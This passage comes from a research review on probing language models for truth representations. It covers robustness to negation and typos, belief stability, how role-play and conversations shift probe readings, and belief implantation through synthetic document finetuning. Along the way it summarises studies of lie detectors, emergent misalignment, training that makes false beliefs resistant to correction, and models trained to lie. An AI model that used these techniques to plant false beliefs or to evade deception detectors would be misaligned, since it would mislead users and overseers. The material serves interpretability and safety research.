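Guessing would give about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original, or about 18% of the time. The actual accuracy of 37–41% suggests that "not" changed the hidden states but didn't reliably reverse the probe's reading. In the last row, the probes had trained on the original version of every test fact and on hundreds of negations from another topic, but they still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned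 some other feature that matched truth in the training statements.

CCS, which needs no labels, did not solve the problem. Its probes achieved a very low loss on pairs of these statements and their negations but were only 50–57% accurate, so they were consistent about negation without detecting which statement in a pair was true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes probes' failures on reworded statements more to the model than to the probe. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and five in Llama-3.1-70B, and succeeded on all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The four kinds of probe also gave more similar results in more capable models, which suggests that the choice of probe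 mattered less in those models.

"Success" here only means an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe that barely beat guessing would count. The trend is still informative, because a probe that classified affirmative statements perfectly but was unaffected by "not" would have an AUROC of 0 on the negated ones. In the stronger models, the direction learned from affirmative statements evidently responds to negation. The study also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using single affirmative and negated statements. These probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", although on three topics they did worse with "or".

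### Typos, unusual word order and translation

A frozen probe's failure leaves open whether the model has lost the information or only moved it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore refitted their probes on each altered version of the text. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The material was Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements and question–answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of questions that often need some reasoning. They altered it in five ways:

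- They made one to five random typos.
- They inserted stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5.
- They negated the statements and reversed the labels to match.
- They rearranged the words to sound like Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the text into French and Spanish by machine.

Some of these changes are severe. For example, adding a punctuation mark after every five characters could turn "The city of Surat is located in India" into "The c,ity o;f Sur!at is. loca,ted i;n Ind!ia".

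To measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 50 if every token has a probability of 0.02. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data is public. Across the versions of the simple statements, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often their six-token sequences appeared in that data, so less common text tended to have higher perplexity.

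A linear probe, the SAPLMA network and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each dataset, the researchers then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means AUROC falls faster as the text becomes less familiar.

| Dataset | Linear probe | SAPLMA network | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
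| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (11 topics) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The study calls these slopes standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor equals the correlation and can't go below −1. They must be on some other scale, so they are useful for comparing datasets but don't show how much a particular alteration lowered AUROC.

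The decline was less universal than the study suggests. With the SAPLMA network, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope on the simple statements, at −1.53, while Gemma 3 4B's was −0.07. All four of Gemma 3 4B's slopes were within one standard error of zero. A flat slope doesn't necessarily mean a representation is robust, since a probe that starts near 0.5 has little room to fall. For this reason, the researchers excluded Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 0.59, from their comparison of model sizes.

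For typos, punctuation and inverted word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the loss. Machine translation errors may have changed some meanings, or the model may connect facts less well to French and Spanish text even when it predicts the text easily.

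Negation hardly affected the refitted probes. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier failure on negation came from the trained probe, not from the model's representations. But a probe refitted only on negated statements can succeed by detecting whether the claim without "not" is true and reversing the answer. So the result shows that the model still represents the truth of the underlying claim, but not that it represents the truth of the whole negated sentence. P(True) doesn't allow this shortcut, because the model has to judge the sentence itself, and P(True)'s AUROC fell noticeably on negated statements.

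This also reduces the disagreement with *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. A weaker model may have the information a refitted probe needs, even if it doesn't represent the truth of affirmative and negated statements along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark found separate directions for the two, which fits this explanation.

### Fragile knowledge or garbled text?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form, tied to the phrasings in their training data. Part of their evidence comes from MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it declined about as steeply. The slope was −0.67 for the SAPLMA network, compared with −0.53 on all questions, and −0.67 for P(True), compared with −0.59. The separation between right and wrong answers therefore depended on the wording even when the model could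 answer the question.

However, the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones. A person who knows that Surat is in India might still fail to recognise the city's name after several typos. The filter shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it could interpret the altered text.

Random typos can also change whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell's statements include "Scandium has the atomic number of 21". If a typo changes 21 to 27, the statement becomes false but keeps its "true" label, so knowing scandium's atomic number would not help the model match the label.

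The choice of layer may have exaggerated the decline too. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original text, then used it for every altered version. If a model needs more layers to work out what a garbled sentence means, a probe at the original layer could miss information that becomes available in later layers. The risk is greatest for Llama 3.1 70B. It has 80 layers, but the researchers tested only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and two near the end, leaving more than forty layers in between untested.

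That model's own answers, measured by P(True), also degraded much less than its probe readings. On MMLU, the slope was −5.30 for the SAPLMA network and −0.92 for P(True). On the simple statements, the slopes were −1.53 and −0.37. If P(True) also started from a high AUROC, the model must still have been using information about the altered statements that the probe could no longer detect. In the 8B model, however, P(True) declined at least as steeply as the SAPLMA network, so a poor choice of layer can't explain all the results.

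It is also hard to attribute differences between topics to how firmly the model knows them. World history had a slope of −2.04 and sociology −0.57, but the world history texts were more than ten times as long on average, and an automatic rewrite is more likely to introduce errors into a long passage. Virology looked extremely robust, with a slope of −0.05, but its AUROC on the original text was only 0.59. Topics with more familiar wording weren't reliably more robust, which suggests that training on more text about a topic may not improve robustness much.

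A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking the model to restate each altered sentence in plain English and then probing the restatement. If AUROC recovered, the model had the knowledge but had trouble applying it to the garbled text. Natural paraphrases would test ordinary rewording better, but Haller and colleagues say they are hard to generate automatically while keeping the meaning and making the text sufficiently unfamiliar. Translation is the closest of their alterations to a natural paraphrase. The decline under translation is their best evidence for fragile knowledge, because the translated text was not garbled or, by their own measure, unfamiliar.

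### Asking about neighbouring facts

Rewording tests one fact in many forms. Xu and colleagues instead test whether a model also knows related facts, on the theory that a fact connected to other knowledge is harder to dislodge. Their measure, neighbour-consistency belief, uses only the model's answers:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are correct, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product of those four shares is 0.36, and the score in this case is its fourth root, 0.77. If the model never answered one of the neighbouring questions correctly, the score would be 0, however well it did on the others.

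The researchers built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring questions about the right answer. If the answer to the main question is Harvard University, for instance, a neighbouring question might ask whether Harvard is in a particular place. Others test something that follows from the answer or ask the model to tell it apart from similar people, places or things.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the score predicts stability, using facts that a model had answered correctly in essentially all 30 samples. They then showed the model other agents giving a wrong answer or discussing a misleading alternative. The table compares the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest.

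| Model | Fall in accuracy, lowest scores | Fall in accuracy, highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Repeated sampling had rated all these facts as equally secure, so the score adds information about stability. But it may do so mainly by identifying well-known facts. Median popularity on a ten-point scale was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring facts were also easier. The comparison doesn't control for either difference. The neighbouring questions also test knowledge of the answer more than knowledge of how the answer relates to the main question. A model could know a great deal about the mathematician Marcelo Viana and still be unsure which offices he had held.

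The study's most striking result is a fall in accuracy to 33.8% under interference that its abstract calls "mild", but every peer in that test confidently supported the same plausible wrong answer. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the set-up. In the main experiments, the same model was still 62% accurate on low-scoring facts and 81% accurate on high-scoring ones when every peer opposed it. A single peer who gave the right answer markedly improved accuracy in both groups.

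Xu and colleagues also showed that training can change stability with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had previously got wrong. After training on paraphrased questions and answers, its accuracy was 92.4% normally and 30.9% under misleading context. After further training to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text preceded the question, these figures were 93.0% and 60.6%. The 60.6% partly reflects the extra training. The method doesn't require the facts to be true, so it could make a false belief equally resistant to correction.

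### Changing which statements count as true

Relabelling tests whether the boundary of the "true" category is stable. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) call their relabelling test P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth) in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. Like Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's graded measure of stability, it draws on Leitgeb's account of stable belief. The latest version of the study covers 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters.

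The test reuses Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's true, false and invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. One invented statement is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The test adds fictional statements about things a model has probably read about, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

The token probabilities support this division. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the names in the city statements had an average probability of 0.236 for true statements, 0.167 for fictional ones and 0.022 for invented ones. Dies and colleagues added a second set of invented names, based on the letter patterns of fictional names instead of real ones, to check that spelling didn't explain the results.

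They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, using sAwMIL, the method that learns from individual tokens. Then they moved one group, such as the invented statements, into the "true" category and trained the probe again. Finally, they compared how the two probes classified the same real truths, which neither had trained on. A true statement that the first probe accepted and the second rejected is a retraction:

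retraction rate = true statements lost / true statements first accepted

Suppose the first probe accepts 90 of 100 true statements, and the second rejects 20 of those 90. The retraction rate is 20/90, or 22%. If the second probe also accepts four of the ten statements that the first rejected, which the study calls expansions, the total accepted falls from 90 to 74. The retraction rate is still 22%, because it doesn't count expansions.

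The actual rates were much lower: in every condition, the median across models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. An earlier version of the study, with sixteen models, had reported rates of up to 32.7% for the probe. The next table pools the latest counts from all 21 models. It includes a control in which Dies and colleagues moved random vectors into the "true" category. These vectors had the same general statistics as real hidden states but no meaning.

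| Moved into the "true" category | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, letter patterns of fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional statements that are true in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The study concludes that unfamiliar statements generally disturb truth judgements more than familiar ones, but these counts clearly show this only for medicines. For cities, the fictional statements caused more than twice as many retractions as the invented ones, and for word meanings the rates are nearly equal. The random vectors, which can't meaningfully be familiar or unfamiliar, caused about as many retractions as the invented statements for medicines and word meanings, and about twice as many for cities.

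### Does a retraction show that the model's belief is unstable?

The model is the same for both probes and produces the same hidden states for the same true statements. Only the boundary moves, because the new probe fits a different group of examples on the "true" side. A retraction might therefore show only that a statement lay close to the original boundary.

The expansions support this objection. When Dies and colleagues moved the invented statements with real letter patterns into the "true" category, the probe stopped classifying 97 true statements about cities as true but began classifying 461 others as true. The losses and gains were 384 and 844 for medicines, and 522 and 1,368 for word meanings. Broadening the category mostly shifted the probe towards classifying true statements as true. The researchers emphasise retractions because they regard giving up a belief as a stronger sign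 of instability than gaining one, but reporting only the losses hides this general shift.

The choice of probe matters even more. The researchers repeated the test with a probe based on Marks and Tegmark's difference between averages. Relabelling the random vectors made this probe stop accepting 40% of the true statements about cities that it had first accepted, 54% of those about medicines and 79% of those about word meanings. They attribute these changes to the probe rather than to instability in the models, because random vectors can easily shift an average. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the low rates from sAwMIL also depend partly on that probe, which was designed to have a stable boundary.

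Dies and colleagues tested the models' behaviour by placing 100 statements from the relabelled group before a question that asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They counted a true statement as retracted if the model accepted it without the 100 added statements but did not accept it with them.

For cities, the median rate was 51% and 53% with the two sets of invented statements, compared with 27% with fictional statements and 17% with fictional statements that are true in their story. For word meanings, the rates were 49%, 67%, 34% and 29%, in the same order. The conditions ranked in much the same order with 20 or 50 added statements, and when the comparison started from a list of true statements instead of no list. The length of the added text therefore doesn't explain why invented statements had a larger effect.

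The study treats this as a match between the models' representations and their behaviour, but the match is weak. The probe results support the conclusion best for medicines, where prompting showed a less clear difference, and they point the other way for cities, where prompting gave some of its clearest results. The two tests also differ in what they change, since a list of 100 statements changes the model's input and therefore its hidden states, whereas relabelling changes neither.

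A model may still take a statement to be true after a prompted retraction. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might reasonably infer that the exercise is about an imaginary world and answer "neither" about a real city. The retraction rate counts that answer the same way as a denial.

Relabelling may still help find statements that a model represents as borderline. The retracted statements often involved ambiguous names, rare words or debatable categories. Examples include Lima as a city in Ohio, "A violin is a string", and morphine as a treatment for colic. They could lie near the boundary because the model is unsure, the statement is vague or its "true" label is doubtful. If their original probe scores were already low, the retraction rate would add little to an ordinary measure of strength. To show that the rate measures stability separately from strength, researchers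 would need to compare statements with equal scores, as Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad did with their graded measure.

Researchers could connect the two halves of P-StaT by training a probe on ordinary statements, then applying it without retraining to the same true statements when they follow the list of 100 invented ones. If the probe still classified "The city of Surat is located in India" as true but the model's answer no longer did, the added text would have changed the answer more than the model's representation of the fact.

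## Does a conversation or a role change what the model represents as true?

Two studies from 2026 come close to this experiment of applying the same probe before and after a change of context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a few turns could reverse a probe's readings on the topic of a conversation, while its readings on general facts held steady. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that a model playing a historical figure readily repeats that figure's mistakes, but the readings of a truth probe on the model change only slightly.

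Context can affect whether a sentence is true, so it is reasonable for a probe's reading of a sentence to change somewhat with context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that text supporting or contradicting a sentence changed the probes' readings of it, but that irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and ran the model on each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe read the hidden state at the answer and learned to separate factual answers from false ones. It trained only on general questions about science and the model's identity. The researchers summarised its readings in a margin score:

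margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2, the question about sound adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe scores false answers higher than factual ones overall. A total near zero can mean either that the probe can't separate any of the answers or that its scores have reversed on only some of the questions.

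The first test was a short exchange in which the user declared it opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end, the probe's margin on new science questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

What the model represented as true about science had probably not changed. Developers train assistants to answer truthfully, so on ordinary questions the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, and a probe could learn either property. On opposite day, the model is supposed to give the false answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data and kept the factual labels. A probe that tracked the expected answer would get these examples wrong, so training should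 favour a direction that tracks factual truth in both settings.

They then gave Gemma two conversations that other models had produced, as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way.

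| Questions | Accuracy with no context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

On the conversation's topic, the probe's readings reversed along with the model's false answers, so they did not reveal an underlying factual view. Adding opposite-day examples barely changed this result. The examples may have taught the probe to handle that one instruction without removing its general dependence on the expected answer.

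The consciousness questions are also a doubtful test of factuality, because Lampinen and colleagues counted it as factual for the model to deny having subjective experiences, and whether it has them is philosophically disputed. They included the chakras conversation partly because its questions have clearer answers. General facts may also look steadier than they are, since the researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well it separated general answers within these same conversations. However, the probe did worse on topic questions than on general ones in every layer they compared.

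The readings reversed in the consciousness conversation when Gemma's replies were scripted, and the result was similar when the researchers kept the user's messages but let Gemma write its own replies. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched direction depending on which one was speaking. Adding one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

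Openly fictional stories changed Gemma's readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after a story, presented as Gemma's own, about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. The comparison would be cleaner if a story and a conversation had contained exactly the same claims.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest one may be worse at following a long conversation. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered those questions no better than chance even without any context.

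Probes trained with CCS, a method that uses no labels, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts, which the supervised probe still classified correctly.

The main probe reads an answer that is already in the text, so it can't show what caused the answer. To test causation, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether "Yes" would be correct, then steered the model along that probe's direction. Without any context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakras questions, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. The effect did not reverse on the consciousness questions, so a steering result from one long conversation may not hold in another.

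### Falsehoods that a character would believe

Sturgeon and colleagues studied ten characters based on historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five based on general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they compared two groups of statements that are false today, those the character would have believed and those the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light" but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a role raised the probe's scores for all false statements, the scores for both groups would rise by similar amounts. A difference between the groups suggests that the scores reflect the character's own beliefs.

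The researchers used several methods to make Llama 3.3 70B adopt a character. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Another gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the character. For persona finetuning, they trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. For character training, they trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

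For comparison, the study included models with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. These models were finetuned on harmful medical advice. The Llama model then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0% before finetuning.

To compare these models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the probe's scores on a common scale:

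calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The calibrated score is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one. If raw scores average −3 for false statements and 5 for true ones, a statement with a raw score of −1 gets a calibrated score of 0.25. The "lift" is the change in the calibrated score after training.

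They also tested how committed each model was to its claims. They placed a false claim in the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Claims defended when challenged | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
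| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona finetuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But falsehoods the character would have believed averaged a calibrated score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. When challenged, Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin model withdrew its claim about the aether, saying in character that he was not a physicist and had spoken with too much certainty.

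That retreat also fits the role, because the instructions described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain why, overall, the finetuned models defended 65% of the true claims their characters would have accepted, compared with 14% of the false ones.

Character training changed the model's willingness to defend old errors and also made it deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

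The three lifts are not strictly comparable, because the +0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two concern outdated beliefs. The misaligned model's 56% defence rate covers 13 categories of statement, including plain factual errors whose lift was near zero. The model therefore defended many claims that the probe still scored as false.

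The figure for character training is particularly uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues describe +0.12 as a lift in one place and as the difference between the two groups of falsehoods at layer 30 in another. At layer 56, that difference is +0.20, which is the safer figure to use because the original probe could not separate true from false statements in chat format around layer 30. Even at layer 56, the estimate ranges from +0.04 to +0.39, depending on whether they refitted the probe and its scale after training.

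Prompting also changed the truth readings. The probe's scores fell for both groups of falsehoods, but less for the ones the character would have believed. At layer 56 the difference was 0.86 in raw probe units, and it was positive for all 15 characters. The difference for character training was only 0.56 on the same raw measure. The evidence supports a small shift towards the character's beliefs under prompting, but not a precise ranking of how deeply each method changes the model.

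The contrast with emergent misalignment is better supported. The researchers finetuned Llama on 7,049 in-character answers, the same number of examples used to train the misaligned model. The resulting model defended 3% of its false claims, while the misaligned model defended 46%, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap.

### Looking for a default belief beneath the role

A model playing a character might still represent its usual view of a claim, even if an ordinary truth probe fails to find it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to read this "default belief", which they define as the stance the model consistently expresses as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question.

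The data covers 1,486 questions and three models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The prompts described the character but did not list its beliefs.

A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which system prompt came before them. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt, as if the model had given either one in that role. Some methods failed this test. On Llama, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, perhaps because a conspiracy theorist would consider the accurate answer a lie.

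Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the system prompt asks for a number in square brackets and the question is 7 + 6. The two possible answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. A truth probe should score the first answer higher. They then changed a standard truth probe one step at a time, with these results on Llama:

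| Probe | AUROC, both answers in the same role | AUROC, true answers break the format |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements, read at the last word | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Also trained on statements in the assistant's turn | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Also trained on forced-opposite answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In one forced-opposite example, the system prompt contains an instruction to answer "No" to everything, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, but "Yes" is still labeled as true. With these examples in its training data, the probe could separate default beliefs from the character's claims in all three models. Fictional characters were the hardest. For the *Harry Potter* wizard, the AUROC was 0.89 on Llama and only 0.69 on Gemma 3 27B, possibly because the models' training data describes that world in such detail that its facts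 mix with real ones.

The researchers discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the model's default belief matches the truth throughout the data, and these results don't show which of the two the probe reads. A sharper test would use questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong and the character gets right. If the probe reads default belief, it should favour the assistant's wrong answer.

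It is also debatable whether the assistant's answers count as the model's own beliefs. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that no prompt can take a model outside the "language game" to reveal what it really thinks, which would also apply to the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant as their reference on practical grounds, because a false answer can mislead a user just as badly when it comes from a character.

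### Why the findings differ

Both main studies found that context moved truth readings towards the role, but they differ on how far. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference, because the forced-opposite probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals, when both answers followed a character's prompt.

The topic probably matters more. The conversations about consciousness and chakras covered at length the claims that the researchers then tested. But the Darwin role prompt doesn't mention the aether, so the model has to infer his view of it. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, readings of facts that weren't discussed stayed mostly stable, much as readings of old scientific errors did under a role prompt. Models may also have less independent information about their own consciousness than about the aether.

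The token's position can also make a large difference. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a complete statement, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the word "Yes" or "No", whose hidden state may carry more information about whether the answer suits the speaker. In the comparison on Llama, reading the end of the turn instead of the last word raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.90. A small shift at the last word could therefore mean that the relevant information is weak there.

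Sturgeon and colleagues also put the statements in the user's turn, where the model doesn't have to stay consistent with them, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's turn. The debate between two models suggests that the speaker matters, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

The effect of probe training is harder to assess because one study trained its probe on plain statements and the other on chat answers. The chat probe's training data included opposite-day examples, but the probe still reversed in conversation. The forced-opposite probe did not reverse under role prompts, but nobody has tested it in a long conversation.

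One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would choose settled claims, such as "foul air causes cholera" (which is false), and have Gemma 3 27B play a Victorian physician, either from a one-line prompt or over ten turns of conversation. The physician would assert half of the claims during the conversation and never mention the rest. The researcher would then present every claim both as a statement and as a yes-or-no answer, in each speaker's turn, and apply both kinds of probe at each token position.

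If the reversal affected only the claims the physician had asserted, the content of the conversation would be responsible. If it affected all the claims, but only in the model's turn, the role would be a better explanation. A reversal only at the words "Yes" and "No" would suggest that the probe was detecting the expected answer.

### Playing a role or updating a belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role, so its hidden states adjust to whichever character is speaking while its knowledge stays the same. The best evidence for this is the debate about machine consciousness, in which what the model represented as true reversed every time the speaker changed. Someone weighing the arguments would remember both sides, and their opinion would not reverse with each speaker. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a narrator can describe a civilisation inside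 the sun without claiming that it exists.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's usual assistant character to a direction in its activations and finds that some ordinary conversations move the model away from that character. If the role-play account is right, factuality readings should reverse at about the point where the model leaves the character. Researchers could check this by measuring both in the same conversation.

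A model's assertions can also depend on the identity its prompt gives it. In the main experiment of *To what extent is Qwen3 32B predicting its persona*, researchers trained Qwen3 32B on documents about a false belief that Qwen3 supposedly held. The model then asserted the falsehood more often when told it was Qwen than when told it was Claude. The effect was moderate for harmless beliefs and much smaller for harmful ones, and it did not appear when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them.

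The alternative is that the model updates a belief as evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, make this precise with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers that fitted a personality, such as a psychopathic one, and then measured how often its next answer fitted too. Their formula for the log-odds of a fitting answer is

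log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the model's starting point, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each new example count for less than the last. Steering with strength m adds a·m, which works like a change in the prior belief.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, with no steering. After 4 examples the log-odds are −2, which the sigmoid function turns into a 12% probability of a fitting answer. The probability reaches 50% after 16 examples and 88% after 36. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after 4 examples. A steady build-up of evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour, which might explain why a conversation can reverse a model's answers within a few turns. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

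The "belief" in the formula concerns which personality applies, and Bigelow and colleagues assume that it equals the probability of a matching answer. The formula's excellent fit therefore doesn't show that the model came to believe new things about the world. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation, because it counts any change in a model's stated views or actions as a belief shift, so playing a role convincingly would count.

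In this form, the two accounts are compatible. The model could use the conversation as evidence about which character is speaking, then answer as that character would. This would explain why the readings swing during the debate, since each change of speaker is strong evidence about the role but almost none about consciousness. *Stories in Space* (2026) applies the Bayesian approach to a similar inference, tracking how a model's probabilities for emotions such as fear and happiness change as it reads a story.

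The steering results are harder to reconcile with the formula. If steering always adds the same amount to the log-odds, it should push the answers in the same direction before and after a conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues saw its effect reverse on the chakras questions. This tests the formula only indirectly, because they steered along a direction for "Yes" answers rather than one for a personality. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the effect of steering was regular only at moderate strengths and usually only in one or a few layers. Curved representations may partly explain these results. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds them in numerical tasks and argues that steering has to follow the curve to control a model's beliefs effectively.

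To show that a conversation had changed the model's beliefs about the world, researchers would need to show that the effect lasted after the role ended. They could follow the chakras conversation with an unrelated request for medical advice, tell the model to answer as itself, and see whether it still relied on chakras. Role-play would be the better explanation if the model's advice and probe readings returned to normal at once, but it would be much harder to defend if both stayed reversed.

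## Does a model believe a false fact it has been trained on?

Training changes a model's weights, so a false fact learned in training can affect every later conversation, whereas a role given in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. Researchers sometimes implant false facts on purpose. For example, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes training a model to believe something false and also to lie about it, as a hard test for lie detectors. The test only works if the model believes the false fact and doesn't just repeat it.

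Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They test it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly?
- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact when it reasons for longer, receives an instruction to doubt itself or argues with an opponent?
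- Internal representation: do the model's hidden states for the false claim resemble those for true statements?

Generality is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, and robustness covers stability, which they left open. A fact can pass one test and fail another, so a single number can't describe its depth.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum and colleagues first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. In one of these worlds, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, use frozen butter, and add vinegar and olive oil to the batter. The detail makes the claim more believable and makes some of its consequences clear. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, and the description can specify whether it did.

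The researchers then train the model in four steps:

1. A second language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and comes up with ideas for documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long, then critiques and revises them.
3. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
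4. They finetune the model to predict the next token of this text, as in pretraining, but don't train it to predict the marker.

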